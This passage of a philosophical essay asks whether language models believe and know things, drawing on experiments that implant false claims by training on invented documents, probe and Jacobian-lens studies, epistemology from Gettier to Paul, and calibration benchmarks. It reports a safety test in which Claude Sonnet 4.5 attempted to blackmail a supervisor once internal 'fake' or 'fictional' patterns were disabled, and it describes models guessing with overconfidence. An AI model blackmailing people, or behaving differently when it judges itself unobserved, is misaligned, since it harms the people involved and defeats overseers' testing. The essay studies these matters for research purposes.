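They compared three ways of implanting a claim in a model: stating it persuasively in the model's instructions, editing the parts of the network that seemed to store the relevant fact, and training the model further on invented documents. The training used 40,000 of these documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, written as if the claim were true and mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. In the main experiments, they implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible claims about recent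 events, while others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks whose answers would depend on whether the claim was true, without mentioning the claim. These included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. To test robustness, they told the model that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find mistakes in a text that agreed with the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. They also used probes to compare the model's activations for implanted claims with those for ordinary facts.

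| Method | Used in related tasks | Survives challenges | Looks true to an ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive instructions | Mostly | Often not | Mostly |
| Editing the network | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly |
| Training on documents | Mostly, except for absurd claims | Mostly, except for absurd claims | Mostly, except for absurd claims |

Training on documents produced the most belief-like results. The model repeated that cakes bake at 450°F and also used the figure in its code and estimates. The researchers implanted claims the same way in Qwen3-32B, a separate reasoning model, and found that giving it more time to reason made little difference. In one case it wrote that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F.

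The robustness tests are harder to interpret than the tests of generality. Belief should respond to evidence, and the chimpanzees in Schleihauf's experiments behaved as if they had beliefs when they gave up a box after a clue turned out to be bad. A model that keeps defending 450°F against good arguments might believe the claim firmly, or it might be poor at revising anything. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning doesn't encourage models to criticise what they already accept. But a person who had read thousands of cookery books that all said 450°F would also need some persuading. A better test would vary the quality of the arguments to see whether good ones changed the model's answer more often than bad ones.

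The tests sometimes gave conflicting results. A model that had learnt the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text stating the law, its response correctly identified the law as false. Schwitzgebel could treat the model as another in-between case, like Juliet. Once we have described when its answers rely on the law and when they contradict it, there may be nothing more to find out about whether the model believes the law.

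### When a probe finds a difference

Slocum and colleagues also gave the implanted claims a harder internal test. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and added 20 facts they had not implanted to the test set. They then trained probes on all but one of these 60 topics at a time, and checked whether each probe could distinguish true from false on the omitted topic. The probes detected most of the false claims. They failed on all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and on three of the five plausible false claims about earlier events. In these cases, these simple probes could not distinguish the false claim from something the model had learnt in the ordinary way.

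Slocum and colleagues rightly warn that the probes' success in detecting some implanted claims does not show that the model secretly disbelieved them. The invented documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, for example, and that could have left a trace in how the model stored the claims. The researchers included true implanted claims to control for such traces, but this may not have removed them all. Similarly, a brain scan that distinguished facts you learnt at school from facts you read in a newspaper would not show that you doubted the newspaper.

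A probe can also suggest that a model believes a claim when it doesn't. Using the model's activations, the ordinary probe classified claims that the researchers had merely put in the instructions as true, and even classified the correct alternatives as false. Yet the model often abandoned the claims in its instructions when challenged. The probe might have detected what was true according to the instructions, as a reader can keep track of what is true in a novel without believing it. The probe's score can't distinguish this from belief. The researchers could see the problem only because they had also tested the model's behaviour.

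### One change and four answers

Anthropic researchers Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find internal states by their effects. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that models have a small set of internal representations that they can report, control and use in reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The idea comes from a theory of consciousness, but the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. The findings are relevant here for what they suggest about the role of these states.

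Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes to the activations at each layer of the network affect what the model later writes, averaged over many contexts. For each word, it finds a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say that word later. The "J-space" is the researchers' name for the states that can be made by combining a few of these patterns. The blogger thezvi, in *No Space Like J-Space*, reports that about 25 concepts are typically active at once, though the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene pointed out that many overlap and thought there might be only about six distinct ones.

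The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes an experiment in which the model had to work out how many legs a certain animal has. The pattern for "spider" was active although the model did not write the word, and the model answered 8. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", it answered 6. In another experiment, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

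A functionalist would hope to find this kind of evidence, because one state affects answers to several different questions and each answer changes to fit the new content. The experiment also bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that nothing about neural networks as such guarantees structured thought. Their claim remains true, but this network seems to have learnt to use a part such as "France" in different combinations. The experiment doesn't show that the network has anything as rich as a grammar. To show that, researchers would want to find internal states that distinguish John's loving Mary from Mary's loving John, and to alter them so that only who loves whom changes.

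The active pattern for "France" is something like the subject of a thought. It is not itself a belief, because thinking of France is not the same as believing something about it. The model must also have stored that the capital of France is Paris and that the capital of China is Beijing, and this stored information is a better candidate for belief. The swap shows that the model can apply this information to whichever country is active.

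In a safety test that bears more directly on belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails that give it an opportunity to blackmail a supervisor. According to The Decoder, patterns for "fake" and "fictional" became active while the model read the emails, before it had written anything. When the researchers disabled these patterns, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. A natural explanation is that the model had taken the situation to be invented and acted accordingly, without saying so. A more cautious explanation is that the patterns directly discouraged blackmail without amounting to any view about the emails. Researchers could compare these explanations by checking whether disabling the patterns also affects other behaviour that should depend on whether the emails are real, such as whether the model tries to warn someone named in them.

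### Is the lens circular?

*Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, objects that the lens is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness, that experiments on language models are very hard to control, and that the paper seems unlikely ever to go through peer review. An objection similar to the first applies to belief. The lens selects patterns because they make the model more likely to say certain words, so it is not surprising that the model can report what the patterns stand for.

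This is a reasonable objection to treating the reports as an independent discovery, but it is less damaging to the experiments about legs and currencies. The lens picked out the "spider" pattern because of its connection with the word "spider", but that connection alone does not ensure that swapping the pattern for the "ant" pattern will change the model's answer from 8 to 6. The researchers also made comparisons with activity outside the J-space. According to thezvi, the model mostly could not report concepts injected there, and changes there usually did not affect its reasoning.

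The Decoder reports that when the J-space was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and answered simple factual questions, but could no longer reason through several steps. Given a Spanish passage by Gabriel García Márquez, it continued in good Spanish but said that the language was French and the author was Victor Hugo. If a network can write well in a language it can no longer identify, then good prose is poor evidence that the states behind it are working together.

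Outside researchers can check at least some of these claims. The Indian Express' *Anthropic researchers find Claude has a hidden ‘thinking’ workspace* reports that Anthropic released code for its main methods and a demonstration that runs on publicly available models. But outside researchers can't make the same changes inside Claude, so independent tests will have to rely mostly on other models.

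### More than retrieval

Block's lookup-table machine had the wrong kind of processing, but no chatbot could work entirely that way because the table would be too large. The internal experiments add some information about what chatbots do instead.

The lookup table has no single place for France, just as it had none for the judge's name. To make the table treat France as China, someone would have to rewrite every entry that depends on the country. In the language model, the researchers changed four answers by changing one pattern.

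Shared steps also save space. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can answer three questions about the state that contains each of 1,000 American cities. Storing each answer separately would take 3,000 entries. Finding the state first would take 1,150, made up of 1,000 links from cities to states and 3 × 50 = 150 facts about states. This resembles Whiten's reason for crediting a chimpanzee with one state that connects many cues to many actions. But the chimpanzee's state was a hypothesis to explain behaviour, whereas researchers have found and changed the Texas features.

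A sceptic can fairly reply that the model is still retrieving facts, first the state and then the capital. But people also answer the question from memory, and they can use the result of one step in the next. Chen and colleagues use the term "model based" for theories on which understanding depends on such internal structure. On such a theory, their formula for falling objects is better than their table even where the two give the same answers. By that standard, a model that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin has some of the right structure, though only a little in this one case.

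Block never gave a complete account of the right kind of processing, so no experiment could show that a model meets his demand. His suggestion that a thinker's states affect one another in the pattern that ours do comes closest to a test. The experiments show parts of such a pattern in a few models, and companies have since replaced several of those models. They have not shown that these parts form a system that keeps its beliefs consistent over time, revises them when it should, and connects them with stable aims. Psychofunctionalists could also object that nobody has yet compared the models' processing steps in detail with those in a human brain. Davidson's question about how words are connected with things also remains, because replacing "Texas" with "California" changes only how the model moves from some words to others.

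### Calibrating the instruments

All the methods in these experiments depend on behaviour or on known inputs to establish what an internal state is about. Researchers therefore cannot use them to read beliefs straight from a brain or a network and stop worrying about imitation, habit or deceit. Ramirez and colleagues knew that certain cells were related to box A because the mouse was in box A when they were active. Probes learn from sentences that people have already classified as true or false. Lindsey and colleagues labelled their features from the texts that activated them, and regard the effects of their changes on the model's output as the most important check. The Jacobian lens is defined by its effects on later words.

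Evidence from inside brains and neural networks does not depend entirely on behaviour. People first trusted thermometers because they agreed with what felt hot and cold, and later used them to correct those feelings. Similarly, an internal measure that agrees with behaviour in clear cases can help in unclear ones. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* says that freezing "directly reflects memory strength and recall", and research on the cells that carry memories has relied heavily on it. But once freezing had helped researchers to identify these cells, they could use them to show that a trace of a visit made in infancy survived in adult mice that would not otherwise have shown it.

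It is harder to know whether such a measure works beyond the cases used to calibrate it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a truth probe has to learn from settled facts, such as which country Paris is in, while the claims people most want to ask a model about are often unsettled, such as whether humans have free will or whether most people benefit from multivitamins. On these questions, a probe that works perfectly on settled facts might be detecting what the model takes to be true, or only what most of its training text says. To tell which, researchers would have to find a question on which the two differ, change the state that the probe reads, and see whether the model's advice changes, for example about taking vitamins.

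## From belief to knowledge: truth, reliability and justification

Suppose a model's behaviour and internal states together persuaded us that it believes Canberra is the capital of Australia. We could still ask whether it knows this. In one way that question is easier, because what knowledge adds to belief can be checked more directly than belief itself. Anyone can look up whether an answer is true, and a researcher can count how often similar answers are true. Philosophers disagree about what else knowledge requires and whether such a count could show that a model meets those requirements.

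### Ten coins

In the early 1960s, most philosophers agreed that a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. The last condition excludes someone who picks Canberra at random as Australia's capital. Gettier's 1963 paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* showed that a person can meet all three conditions and still not know.

In one of his cases, the president of a company has assured Smith that Jones will get a certain job, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he doesn't know it, because it is true of the coins in his own pocket, which he hasn't counted.

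Something similar could happen to the dog at the door. It hears a key in the lock and expects its owner. A neighbour is turning the key, but the owner is coming in quietly at the back. The dog is right that its owner has arrived, but only by luck. An observer who scored its expectations as true or false would count this one as a success. To detect this kind of luck, a researcher would need other trials in which the key turns and the owner stays away.

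### Reliable processes

In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs, whereas wishful thinking and guesswork often produce false ones. A reliable process must produce true beliefs well over half the time but need not always do so, and Goldman left the exact threshold vague. If the belief comes from an inference, its premises must be justified too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) shows why a belief's origin matters with the example of Arthur, who has beliefs that support a conclusion but accepts it only because he hopes it is true. His belief in the conclusion isn't justified, because his supporting beliefs played no part in producing it.

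This theory suits animals and machines because the believer need not be able to state any reasons. It doesn't solve Gettier's problem by itself, since Smith relied on testimony, counting and deduction, which are all normally reliable. Some philosophers therefore add a condition about what the person would have believed if things had been different. Robert Nozick's version requires that the person would not have believed the claim if it had been false. Experimenters can test whether the dog meets this condition by keeping its owner away. If Australia moved its government to Perth tomorrow, a chatbot that relied only on its training would still answer "Canberra". A hermit would too, yet most people would say that he knew the capital until it moved. The condition should therefore probably cover only changes that could easily happen.

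### Kornblith's natural kind

Kornblith (2002), in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*, argues that philosophers should study knowledge itself rather than our concept of it. He gives little weight to intuitions about imaginary cases like Smith's. He treats knowledge as a natural kind, a real category in the world like gold in Allen's comparison, provided the things we call knowledge have enough in common.

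Researchers who study animal behaviour constantly describe animals as knowing things. The book's second chapter, *Knowledge as Natural Phenomenon* (2002), argues that this is more than a manner of speaking, because knowledge, which it takes to be reliably produced true belief, helps explain things about animals that belief alone does not. A scrub jay's belief that there are worms in a certain spot is enough to explain why it digs there, and a false belief would explain the digging equally well. But jays presumably have a memory that forms such beliefs because those whose beliefs about their stores were usually true found more food and left more offspring. The explanation of this capacity therefore refers to truth and reliability as well as belief.

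One objection is that natural selection can favour false beliefs when they are useful. A rabbit that takes every rustle for a fox will mostly be wrong and may live longer as a result. This shows that some useful processes are unreliable, but it is hard to see how a jay could recover hundreds of stores with mostly false beliefs about where they are. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *A Naturalistic Epistemology* raises a different problem, that an empirical study of knowledge will find too many natural phenomena that could be called knowledge. These include reliably produced true belief, true belief of any origin, and true belief that a creature can defend with reasons. Kornblith can answer that reliably produced true belief best explains successful behaviour. That is a good reason to be interested in it, though someone who cares about defending claims in an argument may reasonably be more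 interested in another candidate.

### Sosa's archer

Ernest Sosa allows for more than one candidate by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. He compares a belief to an archer's shot, which may hit the target, may show skill, and may hit the target because of that skill. If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot hits the target more because of the wind than because of the archer's skill. Smith's belief about the coins is likewise true more by luck than by skill.

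Sosa calls a belief animal knowledge if it is true because of the believer's competence. People have a lot of animal knowledge, such as when they see that it is raining. Reflective knowledge also requires the believer to competently grasp that her belief is true because of her competence. The dog that recognises its owner's step because its hearing is good has animal knowledge, but nothing suggests that it has reflective knowledge. Hampton's monkeys, which declined tests when their memory was poor, had at most a small part of what reflective knowledge requires.

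Behaviour can show competence fairly directly, but it is less certain evidence of reflection, because a speaker may give reasons that had nothing to do with her belief. According to the BJPS Review of Books' *Hilary Kornblith, Scientific Epistemology*, Kornblith thinks that people often make up accounts of their own reasoning and that reflection does not make individuals better knowers. If he is right, a chatbot's inability to report accurately on its own reasoning is weaker evidence against its having knowledge than it first seems, because many people who have knowledge share that inability.

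### Norman the clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that reliability is not enough to justify a belief. He imagines Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York, without having any vision of the city. The belief is true and a reliable process produced it, but BonJour thinks Norman isn't justified in holding it, because from Norman's own point of view it is no better supported than a hunch.

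Goldman later replied that people make these judgements using mental lists of processes that have proved reliable or unreliable. We judge a belief by the list its process most resembles. Clairvoyance resembles telepathy and other discredited powers, so we disapprove of Norman's belief even when we are told that his power works. This explains our reaction, but it leaves open whether the reaction is correct. For a belief not based on inference to be justified, Jack Lyons instead requires it to come from a system that developed through learning together with innate constraints, as our senses did. Readers tend to imagine that Norman acquired his power by accident, which would not meet this condition.

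BonJour's verdict would rule out much of what animals seem to know. If Norman lacks knowledge because he has no reason to trust his power, then the dog, which has no evidence that its ears are reliable, can't know by hearing that anyone is at the door. Nor can a two-year-old know by looking that her cup is on the table. Lyons's condition avoids this result. Language models certainly learn, but their design only loosely resembles innate constraints on perception, so it is less clear what the condition implies for them.

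Norman could not gain a reason to trust his power by using it to check its own reliability. Jonathan Vogel makes a similar point with Roxanne, who believes whatever her petrol gauge reads. Each time she looks, she concludes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and after many such readings she infers that the gauge is accurate. She could not have discovered an error, because she never checked the tank. A user who tests a chatbot only by asking it whether its last answer was right is in much the same position.

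### Paul's instrumental knowledge

The philosopher L.A. Paul brings animals and AI systems into one scheme in *Knowledge in Animals and Machines* (January 2026). Her classification runs from *C. elegans*, a roundworm with about 300 neurons, to human beings. One case she rejects is the sphex wasp. In the well-known story, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away meanwhile, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and may do so dozens of times. If the first inspection had given her a belief that the burrow was clear, a second would be pointless. (The philosopher Fred Keijzer has pointed out that the original observations were more varied, and that some wasps stopped repeating the routine. The story is better evidence about what would count against knowledge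 than about wasps.)

Paul proposes that language models can have instrumental knowledge, which she and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim had earlier described as knowledge that a model gains by generating the next word. It requires truth, instrumental belief and reliable production. Paul uses the example of the garden Koraku-en. Suppose a user asks which of Japan's three great gardens is in Okayama, and a chatbot correctly answers "Koraku-en". If the chatbot reliably gets such questions right, and has whatever instrumental belief requires, it has instrumental knowledge of where the garden is. It need not have the knowledge of a visitor who has walked round the pond and could find her way back to the gate.

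Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object to Yildirim and Paul's project because it treats language models as agents when they are only models. One might add that a meteorologist's computer model can predict rain without knowing that it will rain. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge in this sense if a single inner structure is responsible for a whole family of its outputs. The experiments in which replacing one pattern for "France" changed four answers are the kind of evidence that could support this claim.

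### Does the lookup table know?

Block's lookup-table machine is a good test of Paul's conditions. Suppose its programmers have stored a correct reply to every question about Koraku-en. Its answers are true, and it produces them with perfect reliability, so whether it has instrumental knowledge depends on whether it has instrumental beliefs. If any state that leads to suitable answers counts as an instrumental belief, the machine has such beliefs and therefore has instrumental knowledge.

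Paul could accept this result even though Block denied that his machine was intelligent, because instrumental knowledge is supposed to be less than what people have. But then the category of instrumental knowledge would hardly distinguish a chatbot from a guidebook with a good index. Paul also can't dismiss the case as physically impossible, because although a table of whole conversations could not exist, a table of answers about a thousand gardens would fit on a phone.

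She could avoid the result by requiring that one stored state help answer many different questions, such as which city to fly to, whether Koraku-en is further west than Tokyo, and what the weather there is like in August. The table would not qualify, because it stores each answer separately. This requirement would bring instrumental belief closer to the functionalist's notion, and whether a system had such a belief would depend partly on its internal processing. The table therefore counts against the conditions only on their weakest reading.

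### Have models no model of the world?

Paul also claims that language models lack world models. A world model represents how things are arranged and how they affect one another, which a system can use to work out what would happen in a new situation. For example, a visitor with a world model of Koraku-en could find another route if the gardeners closed a bridge.

Two studies of small, specially trained networks had contrasting results. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They found that it had learned to represent the state of the board, and when they altered this representation, its predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained another network on directions for taxi journeys in New York. It gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map they reconstructed from its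 outputs contained impossible streets, and it did much worse when they forced it to take detours.

So a network trained only on sequences of symbols can form a usable representation of the situation behind them, and Paul's claim seems too strong if it rules this out. The New York network supports a weaker version of the claim, that good answers don't show that a system has a coherent model it could rely on when circumstances change. Neither result shows how much of the world a large commercial model represents in this way. A researcher could test this by adapting the closed bridge example: describe an invented garden to the model, close one path after another, and see whether its routes remain possible.

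### How often models are wrong

Researchers can measure how reliably a model produces true answers, whatever instrumental belief is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at OpenAI, explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* why a model may be reliable about capitals and unreliable about birthdays. Capitals appear often in the training text, but many people's birthdays appear once or never and cannot be worked out from a pattern. In a simplified setting, they prove that a model's rate of false answers after its initial training will be at least roughly the share of facts that appeared exactly once. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appeared once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

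Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests give no credit for that. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer mistakes, yet o4-mini scored higher because it had slightly more correct answers. This matters for extending Kornblith's argument to machines, because developers may select a model partly because it guesses, whereas a jay that guesses where its food is goes hungry.

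*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that subtracts points for wrong answers, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets zero. Only three models scored above zero on its 6,000 questions, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 out of a possible 100. Developers have since released stronger models, but some models still guess. In a comparison by the developers of *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic-centred family of models, two of three leading commercial models guessed on almost every factual question they could not answer correctly, while the Jais models mostly declined to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that perfect accuracy is impossible because some questions have no discoverable answer, but that models can avoid false answers by abstaining.

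Abstaining is useful only if the model does it on the right questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested mostly small, older models on terms that don't exist. They wrongly treated a term as real 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether it existed, but 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what it meant. In some cases, the models apparently had information that the term was suspect, but it didn't affect their answer. Models that declined more often on invented terms also tended to decline more often on real ones, so part of their success came from declining more often overall.

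### When 80 per cent means 80 per cent

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. A calibrated clairvoyant, confident when his power was working and doubtful when it wasn't, would have some grasp of his own reliability, which Norman lacked.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, the average of

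(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability that the answer is right, and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 80 per cent confidence scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong, and low scores are better. Someone who guessed among four options and honestly said "25 per cent" each time would average 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and five models did worse than the honest guesser. One human volunteer, who had a minute per question and could search the internet, scored 0.105.

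The score depends on knowledge as well as calibration. The honest guesser is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing, so a model can outscore him simply by knowing more answers. The researchers also compared confidence with accuracy, which measures calibration more directly, and found that Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident in every category. They warn that a stated probability may reflect how a model follows instructions more than how uncertain it is.

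Other tests of recent models give very different results:

| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling open conjectures in geometry | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |
| Naming the author of a text | Claude Opus 5.5 | 15% | 17% |
| Naming the author of a text | Gemini 4 Argon | 22% | 15% |
| Naming the author of a text | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |
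| Questions answered with 80–89% confidence | Claude Fable 5 | 86% | 65% |

The conjectures come from Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. The model chose 100 problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. This selection doesn't excuse the result, since a calibrated system would be right about as often as it predicted on the problems it picked. But it does mean the study can't show how well the model recognises problems it can't solve. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports the results on authorship, where Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with at least 80 per cent confidence in only 0.4 per cent of its answers, compared with 5.1 per cent for DeepSeek.

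The last row is from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) and is based on only 20 answers, 13 of them right. If each answer had an 86 per cent chance of being right, a result this poor would occur between one and two times in a hundred. In a harder version of the task, models from six laboratories gave 167 wrong answers in total, and stated a confidence of about 80 per cent or more for 120 of them.

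Kalai and colleagues tested whether models act on their uncertainty. They told four leading models that "I don't know" would earn 75 per cent of the credit for a right answer, so a model should answer only if it was more than 75 per cent likely to be right. All four would have scored better by always saying "I don't know". This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that the strongest models act at roughly the right thresholds, because a model can apply the right threshold to a degree of belief that is too high.

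There is also some sign of improvement in newer models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that their verdicts on whether a claim was faithful to an article agreed better with their stated confidence than older models' verdicts did. This is evidence that the two outputs are consistent, which calibration requires, but a system's outputs could be consistent and still be wrong.

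### Which questions count?

These figures vary so much between tasks that a model has no single level of reliability. Reliabilist theories face the same difficulty, which is called the generality problem. Suppose a man looks out on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near his house. The process that produced his belief could be described as perception, as vision, or as the visual recognition of maples in good light. Each description fits, and each type of process has its own rate of success.

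Suppose that a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about gardens, with these invented results:

| Class of question | Questions | Right | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gardens | 1,000 | 730 | 73% |
| Obscure gardens | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Famous gardens | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| Famous gardens: where they are | 500 | 495 | 99% |
| Famous gardens: when they were founded | 100 | 75 | 75% |

The chatbot's answer that Koraku-en is in Okayama belongs to three of these classes. If knowledge requires 90 per cent reliability, the chatbot knows where the garden is if we class the answer as one about famous gardens, but not if we class it as one about gardens in general. A correct answer about an obscure garden falls short in either class. A good reason not to use the overall figure is that it depends on what people happen to ask. If 900 of the 1,000 questions had been about obscure gardens, it would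 have been (95 + 360) ÷ 1,000 = 45.5 per cent, although nothing would have changed in how the chatbot produced its answer about Koraku-en. Real models are similarly uneven. Jackson and colleagues found that models from three different companies led in different subjects.

One proposal is to keep dividing a class as long as the division makes a difference to the rate of success. This rightly separates famous gardens from obscure ones, and places from dates. But it is unclear where to stop. If the class contained only this one answer, its reliability would be 100 per cent if the answer was right and 0 per cent if it was wrong, so reliability would be the same thing as truth. Lyons would stop at the psychological process and the factors that affect it in a lawlike way. For a chatbot, these factors probably include how firmly training has fixed a fact in the network, but not what the user is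 wearing. Others rely on common sense, because people mostly agree when they describe how someone formed a belief, but people have had much less practice in describing how a chatbot formed one.

Calibration would reduce the problem for users, who often can't tell which gardens are famous. Suppose the chatbot said it was 95 per cent sure about the famous gardens and 40 per cent sure about the obscure ones. A user who ignored every answer below 90 per cent would have 570 right answers and 30 wrong ones, instead of 730 right and 270 wrong. The confident mistakes in the recent tests show that some models are far from being this well calibrated. When a company replaces its model, the old model's record also becomes less relevant.

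The dog's record raises the same question. If its owner comes home at six every weekday, the dog will be right nearly every time, whether it goes to the door out of habit or because it has heard the car. If it goes out of habit, it will be wrong when the owner works late. If it listens for the car, it will be wrong when a neighbour buys a similar one. We can't work out from the ordinary weekdays which other days to count in the dog's record until we know which process sends it to the door.
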